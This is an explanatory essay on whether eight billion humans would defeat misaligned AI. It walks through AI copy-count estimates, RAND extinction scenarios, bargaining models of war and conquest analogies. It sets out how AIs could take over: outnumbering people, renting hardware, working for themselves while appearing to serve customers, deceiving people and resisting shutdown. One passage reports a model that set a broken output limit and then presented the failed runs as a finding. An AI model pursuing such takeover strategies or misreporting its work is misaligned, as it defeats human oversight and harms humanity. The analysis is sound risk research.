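# The objection that eight billion humans would win any conflict with AI

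## The objection and its assumptions

Some researchers and public figures warn that AI systems could take power from humanity or kill everyone. A common reply is that the AIs would lose. About eight billion people live on every continent and in almost every climate. They own the land, the factories and the weapons, while AI is software that runs on machines in their buildings. The objection is about ability, so someone who holds it can grant that an AI might have every reason to attack and still expect the attack to fail.

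A *misaligned* AI pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. *Human-level AI* can do roughly what a skilled person can do working remotely from a computer, and *superintelligence* is AI far more capable than the best humans at almost all intellectual work. A *copy* is one running instance of an AI model, and a company that has trained a model can run many copies at once. *Extinction* means that every human dies. *Disempowerment* means that humanity permanently loses control over its future, whether or not people survive. Extinction is the much more extreme outcome, and much of the argument depends on distinguishing it from disempowerment.

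### Versions of the objection

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, proposed a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), he states the objection as the study's starting hypothesis, that people are "too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed" for AI to wipe them out with any tool it might have. His team set out to disprove this and came to think that extinction would be very hard to bring about, but possible.

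Rob Wiblin raised a version of the objection based on numbers in a July 2025 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. Karnofsky co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at the AI company Anthropic. Wiblin asked him whether a superintelligence could plausibly overpower humanity or whether, as some sceptics think, it would be "enormously outnumbered" and at a strategic disadvantage. Karnofsky guessed that many of the AIs' obstacles would come from having to coordinate with each other, for instance across different companies, and that people would be in serious trouble if almost all AIs were trying to take over, even for different reasons.

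*The bullseye framework*, by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, makes a much fuller case. Most general intelligences cannot conquer the world, titotal argues, and the eight billion people alive today are examples. People hold all the resources, can live and wage war without the internet, computers or electricity, and will take drastic measures against a serious threat. They also have access to an AI's "brain" throughout its development and can delete it at any time until it openly rebels. A failed rebellion would make the next one harder, because people would then watch for the same plan.

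The comparison with eight billion human minds shows only that one mind of human ability, acting alone, cannot conquer the planet. Empires made up of ordinary people acting together have conquered large parts of it.

A cruder version, found in online comment threads, adds that people reproduce on their own while someone has to build every machine. That is true, but world population grows by less than one percent a year, and factories can expand much faster.

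### The argument step by step

Put together, these versions make an argument with four assumptions, each of which supports a conclusion of its own:

1. People outnumber AIs by a wide margin. An AI side would therefore have too little labour, skill and force to win.
2. People live dispersed over the whole planet, and no attack could reach them all. Humanity would therefore survive.
3. AIs lack bodies and run on hardware that people control. People could therefore switch off any AI that turned against them.
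4. People would fight together. Their numbers, weapons and power switches would therefore all count on one side.

From these it is supposed to follow that AIs could not defeat humanity.

The assumption that people can switch AIs off might almost be enough to support that conclusion without the first two. If people can always cut the power, the number of AIs hardly matters, so showing that copies could outnumber people does not by itself answer the objection. Dispersal gives a different kind of support, because it affects whether anyone survives but has little bearing on who is in charge afterwards.

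Numbers help people only if they act together, and a switch is useful only if the person next to it is willing to use it. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, cites an example from the economist Thomas Schelling in which a mob of twenty fails to overpower one man with six bullets if its members cannot coordinate. *Wouldn't humans triumph over a rogue AI*, an entry on AISafety.info, argues that people have diverse motives, whereas an AI might copy itself and inspect its copies' thoughts, which would make coordination far easier for the AI side. That advantage is less certain if the AIs come from rival companies and have different goals, which is the obstacle Karnofsky pointed to.

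### Survival and control

In the 1930s Australian troops with machine guns tried to kill large numbers of emus to help struggling farmers. In *Superintelligence*, a 2016 talk on his site Idle Words, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski used the episode to argue against fear of AI. The birds avoided pitched battles, scattered and got the better of a far more intelligent enemy. But they won only in the sense that they survived. They gained no say over Australia's farms, roads or laws, and people still decided how much land they would have.

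Those who raise the eight billion objection often argue that some humans would survive because the population is so dispersed, then conclude that humanity would win, which most listeners take to mean that people would stay in charge. Writers on the two sides also use different tests, so Vermeer and Karnofsky could both be right. Vermeer counted only complete human extinction. Karnofsky's 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, counts humanity as defeated if AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

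The same difference arises in forecasting. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 people estimated various risks to humanity. Rose Hadshar and the Institute summarised the arguments participants gave against an AI catastrophe. These were that the logistics would be extremely hard, that millions of people live in very remote places and an AI would have little incentive to go to the trouble of killing them, and that people would defend themselves. The tournament defined extinction as a world population below 5,000, and remoteness is a strong argument against extinction in that sense. But if AIs ran the rest of the planet and 6,000 people lived on in Arctic villages, the forecasters who predicted that humanity would not go extinct would have been correct.

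*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports a follow-up study from the spring of 2023 with eleven people who were sceptical of AI risk and eleven who were worried about it. By the end, the sceptics' median forecast for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.12 percent, and the worried group's was 20 percent. The groups disagreed about, among other things, whether killing all living humans would remain difficult for an advanced AI. The researchers also asked when AI would displace humans as the primary force that determines what happens in the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups were small and hand-picked, and displacement might happen peacefully and with people's consent. Even so, the sceptics were much more confident that humanity would avoid an existential catastrophe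 from AI this century than that humans would always remain the primary force.

### Could they win, and would they fight?

Whether AIs could win a war is separate from whether they would fight one, so a person can consistently believe that AIs would win but will never want to fight. Karnofsky and Vermeer, who otherwise disagree about a lot, both set motive aside and ask what would happen if AIs tried. titotal also separates ability from motive, saying that an AI that wants to take over but can't produces a "warning shot", while one that could take over but doesn't want to is no threat of this kind.

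Beliefs about who would win can nevertheless affect whether anyone fights. Goldstein analyzes this with the bargaining model of war, a standard tool in political science. Two sides dispute resources worth 1. War destroys a share *d* of the resources, and the winner takes the rest. If the first side wins with probability *p*, war is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to that side and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to the other. With even odds and a loss of one fifth, war is worth 0.4 to each side, so both do better under any peaceful split that gives each more than 0.4.

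The bargain can fail when the sides disagree about *p*. Goldstein expects many people to assume that AIs will always be docile, and in effect to put humanity's chance of victory at 1. In the example above, the human side would then value war at 0.8 and accept no less in a bargain, while an AI side that still believed the odds were even would demand at least 0.4. These demands add up to 1.2, but there is only 1 to share. A government that wrongly treated the eight billion objection as certain would therefore be more likely to end up at war.

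Such a war might also lack the limits that restrain human ones. Schelling argued that enemies avoid total war through *focal points*, conspicuous stopping places that each side can expect the other to recognise without any formal agreement. Examples include a border, a shoreline, the line between soldiers and civilians, and the custom of not using gas. Focal points depend on symmetry, since a government that spares enemy cities does so partly in the hope that the enemy will spare its own.

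Goldstein doubts that AIs would have much that humans could spare in return. Any AI system might take part in the fighting, so there may be no AI civilians, and there may be no AI cities or borders either. Data centres may be inside human cities, so attacking them would kill people who live nearby. A human army grows weaker the farther it operates from home, which has given distant countries some protection from each other, but Goldstein sees no obvious equivalent for AI. Biological weapons would harm only humans. He concludes that the conflict could move towards total war even if both sides preferred a limited one.

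This weakens two of the four assumptions. Living far away gives people less protection against an enemy for whom distance matters little, and switching AIs off is a much harder decision if it means bombing one's own suburbs. But Goldstein probably overstates how little AIs would have to lose. Data centres and power stations have fixed locations, and he suggests publicly matching each human city to a computing cluster that would be attacked in retaliation if AIs attacked the city. His analysis also covers only AIs of roughly human power. He leaves out much stronger ones because, he says, models of bargaining don't apply to people who step on ant-hills.

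### The reply from superintelligence

The traditional answer to the objection is about those stronger AIs. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a system with "cognitive superpowers". In Karnofsky's summary, the system could do its own research into building better AI, hack software across the world, manipulate people and quickly generate vast wealth. It could also make plans that no human would detect in time, and design weapons that are cheap to build and strong enough to overpower any army. Such a system puts all four assumptions in doubt, because it could set people against each other, take over the computers it needed and build weapons that reached remote places.

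Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gave the popular form of this reply in an interview with Science Focus. Asked about humanity's chances in a war with AI, he replied, "could chimpanzees win a war against humans?" He added that the best chess grandmasters cannot remotely compete with the best chess programs. *AI can win a conflict against us*, also on AISafety.info, extends the comparison by saying that chimpanzees would lose even if all of them banded together. Some critics of the wider case for AI doom accept this part of it. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, faults a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent advocates of that case, for leaving key premises undefended, but agrees that a superintelligence could probably kill us.

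The reply persuades only people who already accept that intelligence brings this much power. Cegłowski doesn't accept it, and points out that Stephen Hawking could not have talked an unwilling cat into a carrier and that Einstein would have had to use force. titotal makes the more technical case that thinking cannot replace missing information. No mind can reliably guess a stranger's password on the first try from a chat log. For a system of more than a few atoms, an exact solution of the Schrödinger equation, which governs how atoms behave, would need more memory than there are atoms in the universe. Scientists rely on approximations and experiments instead, and titotal expects an AI designing a new weapon to need experiments too, which take time and which people might notice. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes the more general counterargument that there are many forms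 of power, and that it is unclear whether an advantage in competence would eventually beat all the others.

The usual comparisons, with chess and with chimpanzees, also fit this objection badly. Chess players start with equal pieces, so the game can't be used to judge what skill is worth against a vastly larger force. People outnumber chimpanzees by thousands to one, so chimpanzees are outnumbered as well as less intelligent. One can fairly answer that people became so numerous because they were intelligent, but that took many thousands of years.

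Discussion does not seem to change people's views on this much. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, sceptics and worried participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking on video calls. The sceptics' median forecast of catastrophe rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. The worried participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, such as large mammals on most continents. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps.

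Karnofsky finds the argument from superintelligence plausible, but his case does not depend on it. He assumes for the sake of argument that AIs have only roughly human ability, and argues that they could still come to outnumber people.

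## Could AI copies outnumber people?

Karnofsky published his reply to the objection in June 2022, before he joined Anthropic, which builds the kind of system he was writing about. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president. A company that sells AI may gain from a general belief that AI is powerful. But the core of his case is arithmetic, which anyone can redo with different numbers.

In his Cold Takes essay, Holden Karnofsky argues that human-level AIs that coordinated against humanity could win by outnumbering people and controlling more resources. He compares them to a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who try to bring down civilization using only the internet. He thinks anyone who would worry about that population should worry about the AIs too.

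### Karnofsky's calculation

Training an AI model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so a developer that has just trained a model has enough hardware to run a great many copies.

Karnofsky took his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which uses comparisons with biology to estimate how much computation human-level AI might need. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. He assumed that training would take 10^30 FLOP, a 1 followed by thirty zeros, and that one copy would need 10^14 FLOP per second to run:

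10^30 FLOP ÷ 10^14 FLOP/s = 10^16 seconds

The computation that trained the model could run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 317 million years, which Karnofsky rounds to 300 million. It could instead run 317 million copies for a year each. That is about 6 percent of the world's working-age population, which he puts at about 5 billion. The copies would not outnumber people, but there would be more than a hundred for every member of the US armed forces, including reserves.

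The number of copies depends heavily on how much computation each copy needs. Karnofsky's figure of 10^14 FLOP/s is about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. If each copy needed ten times as much, the same total computation would run only 32 million copies for a year.

The number of copies also depends on how long the training took. The figure of 317 million copies running at once assumes a full year. Hardware that did the same training in 100 days would have to be 3.65 times as fast, so it could run 3.65 times as many copies at once, and it would still be available after the training ended.

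| FLOP/s needed per copy | Time taken to train | Copies running at once | Share of 5 billion working-age people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 1 year | 317 million | 6% |
| 10^15 | 1 year | 32 million | 0.6% |
| 10^14 | 100 days | 1.16 billion | 23% |
| 10^15 | 100 days | 116 million | 2.3% |

Karnofsky chose his inputs to fit human-level AI arriving fairly early, around 2036. He says Cotra's central assumptions would have given a larger population, because they raise the compute needed for training by more than the compute needed to run each copy. None of the four results reaches 5 billion, so his argument also depends on the number of copies growing after training ends.

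### How the population could grow

Copies that can do skilled remote work can earn money, for instance as software engineers or financial traders. They can use the money to rent or buy hardware to run more copies, which can then earn more money. Some copies can also look for ways to run on less computation, so that the same machines can run more of them. Karnofsky thinks this could quickly produce billions of copies and a "virtual economy" at least as big as the human one. Growing from 317 million copies to 8 billion takes a factor of about 25, or slightly less than five doublings.

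Karnofsky argues that even if people deliberately ran only a few human-level AIs, one that got access to some servers could begin the same cycle, as long as plenty of computing power remained for rent. The number of copies running at a given moment therefore matters less than how much hardware they could obtain.

He doesn't say how long the doublings would take, and some of the steps have limits. Money can buy chips only as fast as factories make them, and a rush of new buyers would raise the price. The copies would also compete with each other for work, so the billionth engineer would earn less than the first. Better efficiency avoids both problems, but nobody knows how far it can go before gains become hard to find.

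### Estimates from real hardware

In 2022, all of this was guesswork about a model nobody had built. Researchers have since made estimates based on existing or planned hardware.

In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI, estimated that OpenAI could run about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Epoch based this on how many tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, OpenAI could produce in a day. OpenAI seemed to have the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s, a common Nvidia chip, for running its models, enough for roughly 10^25 arithmetic operations (FLOP) a day. Its model GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, so OpenAI could produce tens of trillions of tokens a day. A second estimate, based on ChatGPT's message traffic, was about 20 trillion.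 Epoch combined the two approaches to reach a figure of 19 trillion.

The number of tokens in a person's working day is harder to estimate. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by that gives 80 million workers. But a model may use many more tokens than a person would to do the same job. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has timed how long people take to do a set of software tasks. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on work that takes a person an hour. At that rate, a full day's work would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch combined the thinking-speed and software-task figures to reach 7 million.

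An older method divides the available computing power by an estimate of the human brain's computing power. If a brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, or about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP a day, OpenAI's hardware could match only about 100,000 brains. That is one seventieth of Epoch's central figure. Epoch's post gives the ratio as about one five-hundredth, which doesn't fit its own numbers.

The two methods disagree because the brain-based one assigns every worker a whole brain's computation all day, whatever the job. The token method counts only the computation that current models use on work they can already do, which is about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP per worker per day at Epoch's central figure. Karnofsky's assumption of 10^14 FLOP/s comes to 8.6 × 10^18 FLOP a day, which lies between the two methods' figures. The brain-based method overestimates the computation needed for tasks like debugging, which models can do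 with much less. It may be a better guide to AI that can do everything a remote worker does, if that needs much larger models or much longer reasoning.

A year later, Epoch's *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimated how many agents the whole industry could run. Li and Bye started with projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 through 2027, since the supply of this component limits how many AI chips manufacturers can build. They converted the shipments into the equivalent number of Nvidia GB300 chips, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run at once. They defined an agent as one continuously running session of a model like those behind coding tools such as Claude Code. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives the result for the most capable models as about 30 to 170 million concurrent agents. The estimate for Claude Fable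 5 alone was 30 to 60 million. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model.

A session can run for all 168 hours of the week, while a full-time employee works about 40, so each session supplies the hours of 4.2 employees. The frontier agents would therefore work as many hours as about 140 to 720 million full-time employees, and the 1.9 billion cheaper agents would work as many as 8 billion. People would still outnumber the cheaper agents by four to one, but those agents would work more hours than all 5 billion working-age people could in full-time jobs. By the same conversion, Karnofsky's 1.16 billion copies, in the case where training took 100 days, would work as many hours as 4.9 billion employees.

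The 2026 figures are closer to upper limits than to forecasts. Data centres take time to build, which could delay the hardware, and companies also need chips to train new models. To estimate revenue, Li and Bye cautiously assumed that only 20 percent of the computing power would serve paying customers. If only that share ran frontier agents, there would be 6 to 34 million of them, working as many hours as about 25 to 140 million people. At current prices, even that many agents would imply revenues of $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year, but the leading developers would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if they kept growing at their recent rate. Li and Bye warn that supply might exceed demand. A surplus would worsen the danger Karnofsky describes, because idle machines would be the easiest for an AI to rent.

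Far fewer agents are in use so far. China had 4.95 million active agents in 2026 and could have 197 million by 2030, according to an industry report covered in TechNode's *China's active AI agents could reach 197 million by 2030, report says* (2026). An "active" agent does not necessarily run all day, so these numbers are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

### Copies compared with people

The hours AI copies work are a measure of labour only if the copies can do the job. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards for human employees. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it.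 In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer, then reported the failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November, including newer versions of both leaders, and found that none met the employee standard.

Counting each agent as 65 percent of a worker would be the wrong correction for this, because a team that can't notice when its own experiment has failed may be unable to finish a project at all, however many members it has. But the failures came mostly in open-ended work requiring judgment. The models did better at coding and data analysis, which would probably matter more in a conflict than the ability to make neat charts. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled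 test in which GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, broke into six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked out the attacks from security patches that had not yet reached users.

Other measures also show uneven ability. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges compare the results with a paid professional's work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8 percent of projects, up from 2.5 percent for the best agent when the index began. Mollick (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the newer Fable 5.2 is "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, but still falls well behind them in important parts of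 many tasks. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that 6 percent of mathematics preprints in August 2026 credited AI with a substantial research contribution.

Karnofsky's argument assumes AI that can do the full range of remote work, which current models can't. There may be little warning before that changes. Existing chips can run new models, so if a better model can do all of this work, millions of copies could be running within days of its release. Raising a new generation of skilled adults takes about two decades. The better model might need more computation per copy, which would reduce the number of copies, as the second row of the table above shows.

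Even fully capable copies can't always divide a job among themselves. If a tenth of a project must be done in sequence and the rest divides perfectly, a hundred copies finish it about nine times as fast as one copy, and a million copies only ten times as fast. Weapons research, with its slow physical experiments, probably has many steps that must be done in sequence. Searching thousands of programs for security flaws or writing to millions of people to find a few who will help has hardly any. A large population of copies would therefore help much more with some parts of a takeover than with others.

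The same reasoning applies to people. Their total number matters little in a contest that depends on a few scarce skills. Most of the eight billion are children, elderly, or busy keeping others fed, housed and cared for, and very few could defend a computer network. Epoch's 2025 post put the total staff of the frontier AI companies at around 10,000. If even a tenth of the post's 7 million digital workers could do AI research, they would outnumber those employees seventy to one.

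People own the hardware and are using it. About 72 percent of the AI computing power shipped since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Much of it runs systems other than general-purpose agents. Epoch AI found that the leading laboratories do not use most of the world's AI computing power, and listed smaller language-model companies, image generators, recommendation systems and biology models among the likely users of the rest. Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

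The number of agents the hardware could run is therefore a poor estimate of how many AIs would oppose people. To use the machines for their own purposes, AIs would have to take them from paying customers or work for themselves while appearing to work for those customers. They would also have to cooperate with each other and keep people from switching the machines off.

### Speed, shared learning and growth

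Counting hours leaves out some advantages copies would have over the same number of people. Li and Bye note that agents can work much faster than humans, although the quality varies. If a copy worked ten times as fast as a person and equally well, 170 million copies running all week would do the work of about 7 billion full-time employees. Copies could also pool what they learn, whereas a person who masters a trade has to teach it to others one class at a time. Epoch pointed out in a 2025 post that millions of digital workers could learn from their separate experiences and share the results, so AI systems might pick up missing skills very quickly.

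The hardware is also multiplying much faster than people are. Li estimated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Another year of 4.6-fold growth after 2027 would take the cheaper agents from 1.9 billion to more than 8 billion, outnumbering people even without counting the agents' longer hours. Growth may be slower than that. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a faster surge in 2023. At 2.5-fold a year, the cheaper agents would take about a year and a half to pass 8 billion.

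The cost of a given level of ability is falling even faster. Stewart reports an estimate by David Roodman and Luke Emberson, also of Epoch, that it has fallen about 13-fold a year over the past three years. Epoch estimates that 11 to 63 times as many copies of the cheaper model could run as of the frontier models. If prices kept falling at the same rate and reflected the computation needed, billions of copies with today's frontier ability could be running in less than two years. But some of the fall may come from competition between sellers, which wouldn't allow more copies to run on the same chips.

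## Does being spread out protect humanity?

People would still live on almost all habitable land, from Arctic villages to Pacific atolls, however many copies of an AI could run. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND examined how much protection this gives. They hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, so one convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis. They tested it against three scenarios: nuclear war, disease and deliberate heating of the climate.

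### The RAND scenarios

Dispersal protects people well against bombs. In Scientific American, Vermeer argues that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads. If the warheads were spread evenly over the land outside Antarctica, there would be one for every 11,000 square kilometres, an area about the size of Jamaica. They are too few to irradiate all usable farmland, and the fires they started would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

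The researchers also considered how AI might lead to nuclear war. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), a government might give AI a part in launch decisions, or AI might deceive the people who make them or take control of weapons without permission. The researchers found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction through nuclear war.

They were less sure about disease. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of 8 billion people would leave 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To bring the population below 5,000, a disease would have to leave fewer than one survivor in every 1.6 million people. Vermeer's article still calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat, because he thinks engineered diseases could probably be nearly 100 percent lethal. The RAND researchers were more guarded in their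 report. They could not determine whether extinction was likely in this scenario, but could not rule it out.

Vermeer thinks ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, because people could move as far as the poles. But some industrial gases trap much more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic that people make in a year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. Being spread out would not protect people, because everyone shares one atmosphere. The researchers called this a true extinction threat and a potential refutation of their hypothesis, but they found it unclear what AI would contribute. Someone would have to produce the gases on an enormous scale and hide the production from international monitoring.

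Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction. It would have to aim at extinction, and it would need control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants. It would also have to hide what it was doing and persuade people to help it. And it would have to keep running without human maintainers, because it would still have to kill the last survivors after society collapsed. The team thought none of the scenarios it studied could happen by accident.

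The first requirement is the easiest to dispute. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that catastrophe does not require an explicit intention to harm people, and could come from misaligned AI, human misuse, failing organisations or competition. They count permanent disempowerment and the collapse of civilisation as catastrophes, as well as extinction, so they could be right without contradicting RAND. But some forecasters described accidental routes to extinction itself. One team, quoted by Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, suggested that AIs might cool the planet because computers run better in the cold. An AI that did this could make Earth uninhabitable without having extinction as a goal.

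### What forecasters expected

The forecasters in the Institute's 2022 tournament mostly agreed with RAND that killing everyone would be very hard. One team estimated that two million people live in the Sahara and that about ten thousand belong to uncontacted peoples. The tournament's definition of extinction allowed for 5,000 survivors, about half the number of uncontacted people alone.

When the tournament's forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, the median superforecaster, a generalist with a record of accurate short-term predictions, put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 percent. Both groups also forecast the chance of a catastrophe that would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Comparing the two kinds of forecast gives a rough idea of how often each group expected such a catastrophe to end in extinction.

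| Forecasters and cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, AI | 12% | 3% | 1 in 4 |
| Superforecasters, AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 1 in 6 |
| Superforecasters, nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 1 in 54 |
| Superforecasters, engineered diseases | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1 in 80 |

The superforecasters seem to have thought that being spread out would protect people much less against AI than against bombs or diseases. A likely reason is that an AI could keep looking for survivors. The comparison is approximate because it uses ratios of medians, and the figures for engineered diseases come from a separate survey after the tournament.

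Some of the doubt in these forecasts was about whether advanced AI would exist in time or have a motive to kill everyone, rather than whether it could. In a follow-up survey, superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1 percent if AI that could fully replace human labour arrived by 2070, compared with 0.225 percent without that condition. On motive, one team wrote that an AI would have no more reason to hunt down remote tribes than to exterminate the world's raccoons. That may be true, but it doesn't show that an AI would be unable to hunt them down.

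Another reason not to rely on the exact numbers is that participants underestimated AI progress, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports. Superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but AI reached that level by then. Participants who were more accurate on short-term questions were no more or less worried about long-term risks, however, so we can't infer from the error which group was right about extinction.

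The wording of a question can also greatly change people's estimates. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noted that members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. An Institute employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the staff, but that the wording probably affected the tournament's participants less.

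The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts again in May and June 2026 and published the results in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The median expert put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2 percent if progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 10 percent if AI instead comes to match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The published results do not include a forecast for extinction.

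### Contagion and isolation

A common reply to the argument from dispersal is that AI could use biological weapons. Destroying twice as many towns takes about twice as many bombs, but a contagious disease spreads from person to person, so an attacker doesn't have to reach every town. A larger population only gives the disease more people to infect. Distance does little to protect people who still trade and travel, so an island with daily flights may be more exposed than a closed-off valley near a large city.

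For the same reason, people can protect themselves by cutting off contact. Vermeer expects communities to do this in any pandemic that threatens the species, and he regards these isolated communities as the main obstacle to extinction. An AI would have to find them and infect them or kill them some other way, while the people running its power stations might also be dying. Some groups are already isolated and would not have to react. The RAND report does acknowledge that an attacker might combine several methods, and that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

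An attack that left survivors could also be a disaster for the AI. In his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky called a biological weapon "one of the worst strategies" for an AI that wants power. He argued that it would not put the AI in charge of anything and would make people as angry and alert to the danger as possible while they could still slow AI down or shut it off. Even if they left it running, they would trust it less and watch it more closely. He made an exception for a weapon far more harmful than any pandemic so far, but thought good defences might rule even that out. He also warned that AIs will not always act rationally, so people cannot safely ignore the threat just because it is a bad strategy.

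Karnofsky is much more worried about people using AI to make biological weapons. These weapons have never caused a global catastrophe, but natural pandemics have caused several. He thinks AI could give expert knowledge to the kind of person who now commits bombings or school shootings. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) also mentions biological weapons mainly as something AI could help malicious people create.

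The evidence from 2026 is mostly about this kind of misuse. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a think tank's summary of an international review of AI risks, says that major developers added safeguards to models released in 2025. Their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. The review also reports that only 3 percent of 375 specialised AI tools for biology had any safeguards. Of the best-performing tools, 23 percent had high potential for misuse, and more than half of those were fully open-source. This is good evidence that developers can't currently guarantee safety, but helping a novice develop a weapon is very far from killing all but a few thousand people.

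### Control without killing everyone

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on threats to human survival, argues in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that RAND studied the wrong task. It says that conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. They show enough strength and do enough damage to the other side's ability to resist that the survivors give up. An AI that gained control this way could cause extinction later, by any method and over any length of time.

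Its example is the Netherlands in 1940. German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, after which a country of 9 million surrendered:

1,150 ÷ 9,000,000 = 0.00013, or roughly 0.01 percent

That is about one death for every 7,800 inhabitants. The 99.99 percent in Vermeer's arithmetic is about 7,800 times as large a share.

The comparison makes conquest look easier than it was. A German army had been fighting its way through the country for four days, and the Germans threatened to bomb Utrecht next. More than 2,000 Dutch soldiers had also died. Including them still leaves the share of the population killed below 0.04 percent, but the number of deaths is a poor measure of the force needed. The bombing persuaded Dutch commanders because they could see that Germany could do it again and then occupy what was left. An AI would need an equally believable threat.

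The German occupation that followed supports the Observatory's second step, from control to killing. With help from Dutch officials and police, the Germans deported and murdered about 100,000 of the country's 140,000 or so Jews. Control of the registers, the railways and the police let them kill far more people than they had by bombing one city. But unlike disempowerment, which is permanent by definition, the occupation lasted only five years and ended because armies from outside the country defeated Germany.

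A reader of the Observatory's article replied that RAND had deliberately limited its study to extinction. That is a fair defence, but it means the findings have little bearing on who would be in control. If an AI ran the rest of the world, any survivors in deserts and forests would have to stay hidden for as long as it kept searching for them.

The Observatory also complains that RAND gave no reason why a future AI should keep to three methods humans had already thought of. The researchers could not have examined methods that nobody has imagined, but their finding that extinction would be very hard applies only to those three.

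### Conquest and resistance

Small forces have often taken control of much larger populations. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro and 168 men captured the Inca emperor, who ruled perhaps ten million people. Around 1900, about 1,000 senior officials, nearly all of them British, governed an Indian population of almost 300 million. Britain kept roughly 70,000 British soldiers there, about one for every 4,000 people.

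Cortés, Pizarro and the British in India all had help. Tens of thousands of the Aztecs' local enemies fought beside Cortés, while smallpox killed many of the defenders. Pizarro arrived at the end of an Inca civil war. About two thirds of the army in British India was Indian, as were most of the police and clerks. The greatest danger to British rule in the nineteenth century came in 1857, when many Indian soldiers rebelled, and Britain put down the rebellion partly with the help of Indian soldiers who stayed loyal.

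Dispersed populations have also outlasted stronger armies. The United States had more than 500,000 troops in Vietnam in 1969 but withdrew them by 1973, and its ally South Vietnam was defeated in 1975. Soviet forces left Afghanistan in 1989 after nine years, and American forces left in 2021 after almost twenty. The winners in these wars took over the government, while the Australian emus only survived in remote places.

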